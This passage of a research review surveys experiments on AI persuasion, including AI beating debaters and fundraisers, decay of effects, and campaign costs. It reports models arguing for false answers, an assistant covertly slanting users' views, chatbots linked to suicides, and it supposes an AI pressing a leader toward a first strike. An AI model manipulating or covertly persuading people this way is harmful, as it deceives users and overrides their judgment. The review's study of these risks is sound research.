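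Choosing whom to persuade may matter more than tailoring the message. Costello and colleagues estimated that, in the least persuadable quarter of their participants, belief in a conspiracy theory was 17.5 points higher when the chatbot argued for it than when it argued against it. In the most persuadable quarter, the difference was 39.1 points. In the first experiment, 7% of those who heard the case for a theory moved at least 40 points toward it. People who trusted AI moved further, while frequent users moved less. A persuader who can choose among many officials could therefore look for those who trust AI.

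### From opinions to actions

Ratings on a scale may be a poor substitute for behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 14,779 people in the UK and real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and pig welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter a name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. It also raised donations to the organisation by an average of 8 pence.

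The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation is still possible. The results for individual strategies are more informative. The instruction to use facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine every strategy raised it the most, by 23.7.

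Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. So the AI got many people to act on views they already held, which political scientists call mobilisation. Campaigns care about mobilisation at least as much as about changing minds.

It also suggests that the leaders most at risk would be those who already lean toward a first strike. They may need only a little persuasion, and these experiments show that AI can provide that when the action is easy. The experiments are weaker evidence that AI could persuade a leader who opposes the strike, which superhuman persuasion in the strong sense requires.

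In the conspiracy experiments too, a change in belief did not always bring a similar change in willingness to act. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. Chatbots that argued against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, while those that argued for it raised that share by at most 9 points, even with models that had strongly increased belief. If people behave the same way online, false beliefs picked up in private chats may not spread much further from person to person.

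### Paid participants with little to lose

The design of nearly all these experiments favours the persuader. The participants had volunteered, and the researchers paid them to hold the conversation, chose the subject and had the chatbot argue only one side. However, participants in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which probably made some of them more wary.

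Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much the artificial setting matters. They had 3,160 registered American voters use an AI assistant they had built for everyday tasks. Over eight weeks, the assistant quietly argued against some participants' views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much.

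Part of the reason is that 40% of the first group never encountered the argument. But even among people who did, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark during a conversation about something else is much less persuasive than a whole conversation on the subject. The figures of around 10 points therefore apply to people who have agreed to a debate, and multiplying them by an assistant's total number of users would greatly exaggerate its influence.

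Attention is less of a problem when the target is a key person, because a leader who consults an AI about a crisis has good reason to read its answers closely. But none of the experiments recruited powerful people or asked participants for a serious sacrifice. The most anyone gave up was a bonus of a few pounds, some time, and an email address.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether an assistant's influence builds up slowly, which a single conversation would not show. They gave participants four weeks to get used to the assistant before it began to argue for a position, then surveyed them weekly. They found no clear sign that its influence grew, but it argued in only a handful of conversations with each person.

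## Experiments that set AI against expert human persuaders

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their self-interest. Since then, researchers have set AI against paid amateurs, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. AI usually won in typed conversation, apparently because it can supply far more information in the same time. But the researchers asked people to give up very little, so the results don't show whether the prediction is right.

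### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expected no large lead

Narayanan and Kapoor base the prediction on their view that few real-world tasks depend on speed as chess does. A chess computer calculates so much faster than a person that a human partner can do little better than follow its advice. They believe that in persuasion, as in forecasting elections, skilled people already perform close to the limit and chance causes most of the remaining failures.

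They included the condition about self-interest because earlier tests had required little of people. Some only asked people whether they believed a claim, and others asked them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do willingly. They were thinking particularly of human persuaders who were trained and worked in teams with simple automated tools. They conceded that the prediction was imprecise because they hadn't decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

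### Paid amateurs

In the first experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either another participant or Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, software randomly told the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

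Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% of the time when it was a human. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for a wrong answer, at 45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right, compared with 62.4% on questions where a human tried to mislead them and 55.1% where Claude did. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was significantly more persuasive than humans only when it argued for wrong answers.

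This is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's condition than an opinion survey is, because a quiz taker who believed a false argument lost money. But the quiz takers did not know they were acting against their own interest, and tricking someone into a mistake is different from getting them to accept a loss they can see. The human competition was also weak, since the persuaders were ordinary online participants who wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70.

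Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank by about a point per question, from about 13 points at the start of the quiz to roughly 4 by the tenth question. The humans' success rate stayed level, while Claude's fell mainly on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that people trusted Claude less once they had caught it in an error. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5% after a quiz taker had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Catching a human persuader in this way made no significant difference to compliance.

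That protection depends on people being able to spot the errors. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow a reliable assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one only 21% of the time. Without that feedback, participants followed the consistently wrong assistant 48% of the time and the reliable one 38% of the time. The questions were harder than those in the quiz. People who tried them alone in a preliminary test got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants were poorly placed to catch the assistant's mistakes.

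### Champion debaters

Hackenburg and colleagues ran contests with much stronger human competitors between October 2025 and May 2026. Across four experiments, they collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI competitors were leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In the first three experiments, the conversations were about UK policy, and the models had instructions to persuade by providing information.

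The first experiment compared AI with three groups of human persuaders: randomly chosen laypeople, laypeople who had advanced through a four-round online persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters. The experts could choose their issues and research them in advance, and they competed for cash bonuses of £1,000. Each debater also held about five practice conversations. AI was more persuasive than every group, and it beat the debaters by 6.0 points on the 100-point scale.

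AI also converted 48% of opponents, compared with 24–34% for the human groups. Because people were randomly assigned, each group should have had about the same share who would have crossed the midpoint anyway, so most of the gap is probably due to the persuaders.

A group's average could hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so the researchers also estimated how persuasive each person was. None of the 318 individual estimates from the first two experiments exceeded the AI's average effect of 13.9 points. People within the same group differed little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. However, each elite debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, too few to measure one person's skill precisely. The estimates show that people who can match AI are rare among debaters and online volunteers, but they don't rule out that a few exist. Hackenburg and colleagues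 note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap between the debaters and the AI by helping the debaters and restricting the AI. They gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments. They also ran a version of the AI that had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them.

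| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters before coaching | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

Coached debaters still lost to the unrestricted AI but tied with the slowed one. The gap between debaters and AI was about 2 points smaller after coaching. Coaching may not explain the whole reduction, because the comparison is across two experiments and returning debaters also had more experience with the task.

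Limiting the AI's message length took some ingenuity, because the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers reset the target each day to correct for what had happened so far. If E is the debaters' average message length, M is the AI's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed, the next day's target is

target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

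Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words and the AI had averaged 60 by the halfway point. The new target would be (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the AI's final average to 51.

The tie suggests that AI's lead over experts comes from how much it can write in the time available. But even the slowed AI did as well as elite debaters who had trained specifically to beat it.

### What the number of claims explains

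Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to the number of checkable claims it made, as in the levers study. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically significant difference between AI and humans.

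Participants' ratings fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only about half as much, and they found the slowed AI more human-like.

Persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same amount. If the slowed AI lost its 4.2 points only because it made fewer claims, each doubling adds roughly 2.6 points. An AI that already makes 37 claims would then need 74 to gain another 2.6 points, and few people would read that many.

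The experiments also give reasons to doubt that AI won because it sounded more certain, or that the humans lost because they preferred the wrong strategy. Liu and colleagues had found that Claude's lead in the quiz was partly linked to words of total certainty, such as "absolutely" and "completely". But in the contests with experts, AI used fewer such words than the humans did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. The humans reported relying more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts in 71% of their conversations. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

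The slowed AI made fewer claims, but it also wrote shorter messages and took longer to reply, and nobody randomly varied the number of claims alone. A wait of a minute and a half may itself reduce persuasion because people's attention wanders. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count did, which is some evidence that content mattered as well as length.

It is also unclear why more claims would persuade more people. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given person. Or people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one. If the list works by including the right argument, an AI that already knew which argument would appeal to a minister could persuade the minister with a short message. If people are impressed by quantity, a minister who examines each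 argument should be harder to persuade.

Whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). False and true claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. People without the time or means to check what they read therefore can't be relied on to catch a persuader that invents evidence.

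### Professional fundraisers

Competitive debaters are used to persuading judges, which may be a different skill from persuading strangers. For the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The researchers paid them £140 an hour and gave them the policy issues a week in advance. The canvassers moved opinions by 6.9 points, and AI moved them 5.9 points further than the canvassers did.

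The fourth experiment tested the canvassers at their own job, raising money for charity. Their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to persuade people to give the charity some or all of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

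Afterwards, participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about what might have moved them to give, and found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. People may rate whoever convinced them higher on everything, so these answers don't show which technique worked. But they do count against the idea that AI persuades better with facts but doesn't connect with people emotionally.

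The format put the fundraisers at a disadvantage, though. They normally work by voice, often face to face, but here they had to type every message from scratch. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. A canvasser who could paste in prepared facts might have narrowed the gap.

### Has the prediction failed?

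In text conversations, AI is superhuman in the weak sense, and speed seems to be a large part of why. This counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since they expected speed to matter in few areas outside games like chess. Their allowance for "limited patience" might cover some of this advantage, because a person could in principle write 300-word replies full of facts if both sides were willing to wait.

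The prediction is about people acting against their own self-interest. Measuring policy opinions or a £1 donation barely tests that, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to charity as a test. The quiz takers did act against their interest, but without realising it, and their human persuaders were untrained. None of these experiments included a team with simple tools, which Narayanan and Kapoor considered the strongest human competitor.

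*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, argues that events are already proving the prediction wrong. It cites an experiment in which GPT-4, when given personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than humans in one-to-one debates. It also cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II, possibly encouraged by a companion chatbot. The debates measured opinions, so they have the same weakness as the other experiments. The individual cases are terrible, and they are a reason not to assume that AI can influence people only on trivial matters. But they don't show what these people would have done without a chatbot, or whether a trained human could have influenced them as much.

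The prediction therefore remains untested in its strict form. A fair test would have AI and skilled humans compete to persuade people to make a serious sacrifice for no good reason, and few ethics committees would allow that. Waiting for such a test is risky because AI is improving while human persuaders stay about the same. Chen and colleagues note that older models were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, while the models of late 2025 were more persuasive.

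### Where an advantage in volume would matter

A campaign to persuade millions can use AI's advantage directly, since one model can hold any number of long, fact-filled conversations at once, but getting people to read them is difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues expect wealthy organisations to be able to replace professional persuaders in text campaigns, though cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer rivals. They also note that if both sides of a contest use the same few models, influence could pass to the companies that decide which positions those models will argue for.

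It is less clear that the advantage would carry over to a busy, guarded and well-advised leader. The experts in these contests had to write every message on the spot, whereas a leader's advisers can spend days on a briefing and include as many facts as an AI could. AI's speed would matter more in private, where the leader could ask a follow-up question at night and get a detailed answer at once while the advisers are asleep.

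A lack of time would only partly weaken the AI. Cutting its claims by two-thirds and making it wait reduced its effect by 4.2 points, which is less than a third of the usual effect. A leader who reads only short replies would still face an AI about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

Opposition from advisers may be a better defence. People heard only one side in most of these experiments, but in *This House Debates AI* (2026), a language model faced human experts in formal debates, and five independent raters judged each one. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth among 21 debaters. Raters generally gave it higher marks than humans for clarity and confidence, but not for evidence or for how convincing it was. So AI's lead may largely disappear when a capable person answers its arguments in front of the same audience. An adviser can do that for a leader only if the leader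 tells them about the conversation with the AI.

Advisers may also have the leader's trust. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, and the researchers caution that AI may not keep its lead over people the listener already knows. But Jones and colleagues found that participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers, who were also strangers, 65% of the time. Their finding about feedback is also worrying here, because a leader who is told that an enemy is about to attack may not learn whether the warning was true until it is too late, and may never learn if the leader strikes first.

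To persuade a guarded person, the persuader also has to find out what that person knows and wants. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which the target must choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all the facts about the proposals, while the target is missing some. Two of the facts would lead the target to choose the persuader's favourite, but the full set would lead it to choose a different proposal. To win, the persuader has to work out which facts to reveal and which to hold back.

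In one experiment, the target was a program that responded only to relevant facts and revealed nothing unless asked. OpenAI's model o3 did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued, but no better than chance when it had to find out by asking. Human persuaders did moderately well in both cases. When the targets were people, o3 outperformed the human persuaders, though its lead was statistically significant only when it had information about the target. Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 can succeed through rhetoric without working out what the other person is thinking. o3 would have struggled to persuade a leader who reveals little and ignores rhetoric. This is less reassuring about newer models, or about an assistant that can already read the leader's messages.

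Even if a large amount of information changed a leader's opinion, the leader might not act as the persuader wants. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, the versions of the AI that people said they learned more from also changed their opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment. But the correlation between learning and signing the petition was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero.

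## Follow-up studies on how long the change lasts

Most of the change in political opinion after a conversation with an AI fades within months, and more than half of it may be gone within weeks. Researchers measure this by asking participants the original questions again later. The share of the change that remains ranges from about 14% for policy views after ten months to nearly 100% for conspiracy beliefs after two months.

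### How much remained

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports the most lasting effect. In its experiment, a chatbot argued with each participant against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and had not risen again two months later.

Changes in political opinion are less durable. In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again a month after they had talked with GPT-4o about UK policies. By then, 36% of the effect remained from the experiment's first round of conversations and 42% from its second. Lin and colleagues estimated that roughly a third of the shift in their American participants remained about six weeks after a chatbot had argued for Harris or Trump. Vargiu and Nai point out that this persistence is evidence that the original shifts were not just volatile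 answers.

The longest follow-up comes from the contests between AI and expert persuaders. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants back, and 2,782 rated the policies again, a median of ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

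People from the fundraising experiment received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their conversation, and could again give any part of it to Save the Children. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second gift. People who had talked to the AI gave an average of 1.4 pence more than those who had talked to canvassers (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0), down from 14.7 pence more the first time.

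| Follow-up | What people rated or did | Delay | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 2 months | About 100% |
| Levers study | UK policies | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | About 6 weeks | 26–34% |
| Expert contests, AI | UK policies | 5–10 months | 14% |
| Expert contests, humans | UK policies | 5–10 months | 5%, possibly zero |
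| Expert contests, AI | Donations | 4.5 months | None detected |

### How reliable the figures are

The range for Lin and colleagues comes from two calculations. The simpler one compares, at the follow-up, people who heard the case for Harris with those who heard the case for Trump. It gives a retention of 26%, but with so much uncertainty that the true figure could be zero. Lin and colleagues had planned to use each person's immediate change to predict the change still visible later, which gave 34%. They preferred this method because it is more sensitive. In 400 simulated experiments, it detected a lasting effect 85% of the time, compared with 41% for the simpler one.

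The extra sensitivity can also make a rating mistake look like lasting persuasion. Suppose someone misplaces the slider before the conversation, then puts it in the right place afterwards and again six weeks later. The calculation counts this as a lasting change, even if the chatbot had no influence. Lin and colleagues adjusted for the first rating, but that removes only part of the problem, so 34% may be too high.

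The simple comparison avoids this bias because it relies on random assignment, but it is very noisy. When Lin and colleagues applied it to voting intentions, the gap between the two groups in support for Harris was still 3.0 percentage points, down from 3.1, while the gap in support for Trump had fallen from 2.2 points to zero. There is no obvious reason why one effect would last and the other vanish, so chance is the most likely explanation.

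Dropouts are another source of error, since people who found the conversation memorable may be more likely to return. About 16% of Lin and colleagues' participants didn't return. If the effect had disappeared in all of them, retention would be about a quarter instead of a third. In the expert contests, about 31% of the people who had discussed policies didn't return. The same pessimistic assumption would cut the remaining effect from 1.9 points to about 1.3, or 10% of the original effect. People who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, so dropouts probably don't explain AI's remaining lead.

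Hackenburg and colleagues also did not preregister the ten-month follow-up, meaning they had not published a plan for it in advance. They reused the statistical models they had registered for the original experiments, so they had less freedom to pick a flattering analysis. But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for AI's remaining effect of 0.4 to 3.3 points, or retention of 3% to 26%.

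Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a difference still present months later, even a small one, makes it less likely that participants originally moved the slider just to please the researchers or without paying attention.

### Fast loss, then slow loss

If persuasion faded at a constant rate, the same share of whatever was left would disappear every month. Let r be the share that survives each month. The ten-month result then gives

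r^10 = 1.9 ÷ 12.9 ≈ 0.147, so r ≈ 0.83

An effect that keeps 83% of its size every month halves in about 3.6 months. That 83% is about twice the share found in the levers study after one month. About 77% should remain after six weeks, but Lin and colleagues found a third or less. Imprecision in the ten-month result can't explain the gap, because a constant rate would leave about 71% after one month even if the true effect remaining at ten months were only 0.4 points.

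The calculation also fails in the other direction. If only 40% of the effect survived each month, about one ten-thousandth of it (0.4^10) would remain after ten months, and AI's 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.001 points.

The figures are consistent if much of the effect fades quickly and the rest fades slowly. Suppose 40% is left after one month and 15% after ten. The effect then loses 60% of its size in the first month, but the remainder takes about six months to halve.

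Zaller's theory would predict roughly this, because arguments that come to mind easily just after a conversation soon become harder to recall. Whatever the person has learned should last longer.

However, the calculation combines different experiments. The people in the levers follow-up had talked to GPT-4o, while most of the AI models in the expert contests were newer. The issues and participants also differed, and some people in the contests returned after five months rather than ten. Perhaps the effects of the newer models' arguments faded more slowly from the start. To settle this, researchers would need to survey the same people after a week, a month and a year.

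*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of human-written newspaper opinion pieces, whose effect fell by about half in ten days and then held steady for up to a month. But it also cites research on campaign advertising and other topics in which most of the effect disappeared quickly.

In the expert contests, the share of the initial effect that remained at follow-up was at least as large for AI as for humans. There was reason to expect AI's influence to fade faster, because its long, rapid messages may give people less chance to think of objections, and psychologists have found that opinions formed with less thought tend to be less durable.

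### Why conspiracy beliefs may last differently

What people hear after the conversation may explain why changes in conspiracy beliefs lasted longer than changes in policy views. Someone who has stopped believing that the moon landings were faked might not hear another argument for the theory for months, while someone who has changed their mind about immigration may hear the opposite case on the news that evening. Baum and colleagues similarly suggest that persuasion may be short-lived when people are likely to run into conflicting information in daily life.

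The claims also differ. Conspiracy theories are mostly false, so a person who later checks the chatbot's rebuttals will usually find that they were correct. Policy questions depend partly on values. Learning that a tax raises less money than expected doesn't settle whether the tax is fair, and a person's old sense of fairness may gradually lead them back to their original view.

How much people already know could also matter. In their replies to the reviewers of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, Lin and colleagues note that AI moved conspiracy beliefs about as much as it moved opinions in the Canadian and Polish elections, but roughly ten times as much as it moved opinions in the American one. They suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that a few more facts made little difference. That explanation covers only the size of the initial effect, not how long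 it lasted. But voters who have heard a lot about Trump before the conversation will also hear a lot afterwards, which could make the effect fade.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested only arguments against conspiracy theories, so their result doesn't show that a false belief would last as long if an AI had talked someone into it. Friends, news reports and events would tend to support a correction but could contradict a false belief. A false belief that nobody else knows about, such as a leader's private suspicion of a general, would be less likely to be corrected.

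### Repeated conversations

The earlier calculation for a slanted assistant also applies to monthly conversations. If each one adds s points, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives until the next, the total just after each conversation approaches

s + rs + r²s + … = s ÷ (1 − r)

With r = 0.4, which is close to the one-month figures for policy views, the limit is about 1.7s. If each conversation adds 10 points, the total is 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it levels off just below 17. Before each new conversation, the total falls back to less than 7. On these assumptions, a year of monthly conversations would shift views only slightly more than three months of them.

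The formula may underestimate the total, because it assumes that an old shift fades as quickly as a new one. If 40% of each shift is left after a month, and about 89.5% of the remainder survives each later month, the leftovers pile up and the limit rises to

s × (1 + 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.895)) ≈ 4.8s

The slanted assistant in the earlier example adds 0.2 points a month, and its effect would still level off at about 1 point. If 60% of the accumulated shift disappeared every month, the effect would level off at only a third of a point. A slanted assistant's long-run influence therefore depends heavily on the slow part of the decay, which researchers have measured least.

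Both formulas assume that every conversation adds as much as the first, which can't continue for long. If s were 10 points, the higher limit would be 48 points, but someone who starts at 60 on a 100-point scale has only 40 points left to move. If each conversation instead added half as much as the one before, the total would never exceed s, and the later conversations would only slow the decline.

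Baum and colleagues tested whether a second exposure adds as much as the first. In November 2017, they had Americans read a short article about legalising marijuana, presented as coming from Fox News or MSNBC, or an article about grocery shopping. A week later, they repeated the procedure. Among people who could not choose their article in either week, two partisan articles were not reliably more persuasive than one.

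This is weak evidence against accumulation, because the experiment, which divided 1,194 people among nine combinations of articles, was far too small to detect it. For Fox News, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of two articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one. The second article could therefore have doubled the effect, added nothing or backfired.

Baum and colleagues calculated that if the second Fox article added exactly as much as the first, even a stripped-down experiment would need 11,028 people to have a good chance of showing that two articles have a larger effect than one. Keeping all nine combinations would require 33,083 people. They think it more likely that the second article adds less, which would require an even larger experiment. One earlier experiment they review found a smaller gain from a second partisan editorial, and another found no gain from repetition.

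A chatbot might do better than a second article, because it can offer new arguments and answer objections the person has thought of since the last conversation. But new arguments probably have diminishing returns too. In the expert contests, each doubling of the number of factual claims added roughly 2.6 points. If claims add up across conversations as they do within one, a second conversation with as many new claims as the first would add about 2.6 points, a fifth of the first conversation's effect. The chatbot would gain more if the person had forgotten much of the first conversation, because it could then also restore some of the effect that had faded.

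Chatbots are much more persuasive than the articles, so an experiment on repeated AI conversations should need far fewer people than Baum and colleagues' figures suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues call for such research. The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues came closest, but its assistant raised the subject too rarely for the experiment to settle the question.

### Votes months away and decisions within hours

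Decay weakens mass persuasion most when people have one conversation and act on it much later. If a campaign's conversations move a million voters by an average of 12.9 points on the day, the average shift falls to about 5 points after a month and 1.9 points after ten months.

A campaign that can have only one conversation with each voter should therefore wait until the last few days. Human canvassers can't wait that long on a large scale, because they need weeks or months to reach everyone. An AI system could hold a million conversations in a weekend, if enough voters agreed to talk to it. So even though AI's effects also fade, fading may hurt human campaigns more than AI ones.

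Timing matters less for a slanted assistant because its users keep coming back. Decay matters mainly because it makes the harm partly reversible, though it can't undo votes cast before the influence fades. If journalists exposed the slant and the developer removed it, much of the most recent influence would probably fade within a month, but influence that had built up earlier would take longer.

The shift could last longer if persuaded people began to seek out sources that agreed with them. Baum and colleagues found no sign of this in their marijuana experiment, where the article people read in the first week did not significantly affect which outlet they chose in the second. Even so, the effect of the Fox article was still present two weeks after people read it, and was if anything larger. In a later experiment, people who watched an MSNBC clip said the government should break up more of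 nine large technology companies than a control group did. The difference averaged 0.49 companies at first and 0.23 a week later. Nearly half of the participants had dropped out by then, but the result suggests that a short clip shown once can influence a vote several days later.

When the target is a key person, persuasion has to last only until they act, which might be an hour for a leader who orders a first strike after talking to an AI. If 60% of the effect disappears over a month at a steady rate, only about 3% disappears on the first day. The first-day loss could be larger, because none of the political follow-ups measured opinions between the end of the session and about a month later. However, Baum and colleagues cite research in which the effects of partisan news lasted at least two days.

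A compulsory delay before such an order takes effect would therefore help mainly by giving advisers time to object, since waiting a day would do little to make the leader forget the argument. An action can outlast the opinion behind it. In the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on what people gave months later, but Save the Children kept the original donations.

When a plan takes longer, the effect of persuasion has more time to fade. A minister who must protect a secret programme for a year has to stay convinced while colleagues argue against it and events give reasons to doubt it. One conversation would probably not be enough, but an AI adviser that the minister consulted every day could keep making the case for it.

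Average retention, like an average persuasive effect, hides differences between people. Retention of 14% could mean that everyone keeps about a seventh of the original shift, or that one person in seven keeps all of it while the others return to their old views. Someone who needs a single official to stay loyal to a plan for months would have a much better chance in the second case.

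## Estimates of reach, cost and effect outside the laboratory

Most of the cost of AI persuasion outside paid surveys comes from getting people's attention. In the main estimate so far, chatbots are somewhat cheaper than video advertisements, on the assumption that chatbots work as well in real life as in experiments while advertisements keep only 1% of their effect. If both lose the same share of their effect, advertisements are roughly 50 to 75 times cheaper.

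### A chatbot against a campaign video

The estimate comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared chatbots with videos in two experiments with 10,417 people and then worked out the costs. In the first experiment, run in December 2024, some participants watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he wanted illegal immigrants to qualify for in-state college tuition. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a five-point scale, the video raised support for such policies by 0.35 points and the chatbot by 0.36. It made no difference whether the chatbot introduced itself as an AI or as a Texas teacher called Nicole.

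The two effects also faded at the same rate. About 56% of each remained after five weeks, a larger share than the levers study found after one month.

The teacher's video was much longer than a normal campaign advertisement, and the researchers had picked it because it had worked well before. The second experiment, in March 2025, used advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds and added two issues, the minimum wage and transgender people's access to restrooms. On immigration and the minimum wage, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as the advertisements. It did worse on restrooms, where it raised support by 6.0 percentage points, compared with 9.8 for the advertisement. Across the three issues, the chatbot and the advertisements persuaded the same share of people.

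### From an advertisement to a conversation

People have to choose to talk to a chatbot, whereas YouTube can show them an advertisement while they wait for something else. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding people who would talk to one. They first spent $199.74 on advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat with an AI. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and drew 650 clicks, but only 55 people typed anything to the chatbot.

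They then ran a second advertisement that offered people $1 for a conversation:

| Step | People | Share of those who saw the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the advertisement | 8,253 | 100% |
| Took the survey | 248 | 3.0% |
| Wrote at least one message to the chatbot | 102 | 1.2% |
| Wrote at least two messages | 73 | 0.9% |

The third method was to hire people on Prolific, the survey website that had supplied the participants for the experiments. A conversation cost $2.39 on Prolific, $2.64 through the advertisement that offered money and $3.68 through the one that didn't.

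Chen and colleagues turned these figures into a price per persuaded voter by assuming that each conversation had the effect they measured five weeks after the first experiment, about 5 percentage points. At that rate, a campaign would need 20 conversations for each additional supporter, costing $48, $53 or $74. The 5 points are close to the average for three questions about immigrants and college costs. On the tuition question alone, the effect was about 7 points, which would lower the price for chatbots and videos by the same proportion. "Persuaded voter" here means one more person who supports a policy in a survey, since nobody counted votes.

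The $53 figure understates the chatbot's cost because it counts anyone who sent a single message as having had a full conversation. The typical participant in the experiments wrote four messages, totaling about 100 words. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least two messages raises the cost to about $73.

The AI cost only about 5 cents per conversation, roughly 2% of the total. Nearly all the rest was spent on getting people's attention, so a cheaper model would barely reduce the total cost.

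The supply of participants is also a problem. Prolific had around 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 additional supporters. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the $1 offer to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations of at least two messages and 57,000 supporters. They thought even this might be too high, because people respond better to a university than to other organisations.

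In the earlier example of a referendum with 40 million voters and a lead of 200,000, a campaign would have to switch just over 100,000 people. At the same rate of response, showing the offer to every voter would win over about 17,500.

These costs matter much less when the target is one key person. At $48 each, 100,000 voters would cost $4.8 million. A persuader targeting one minister could spend that whole sum on preparation and getting access, and the conversation itself would cost almost nothing.

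### The discount that decides the comparison

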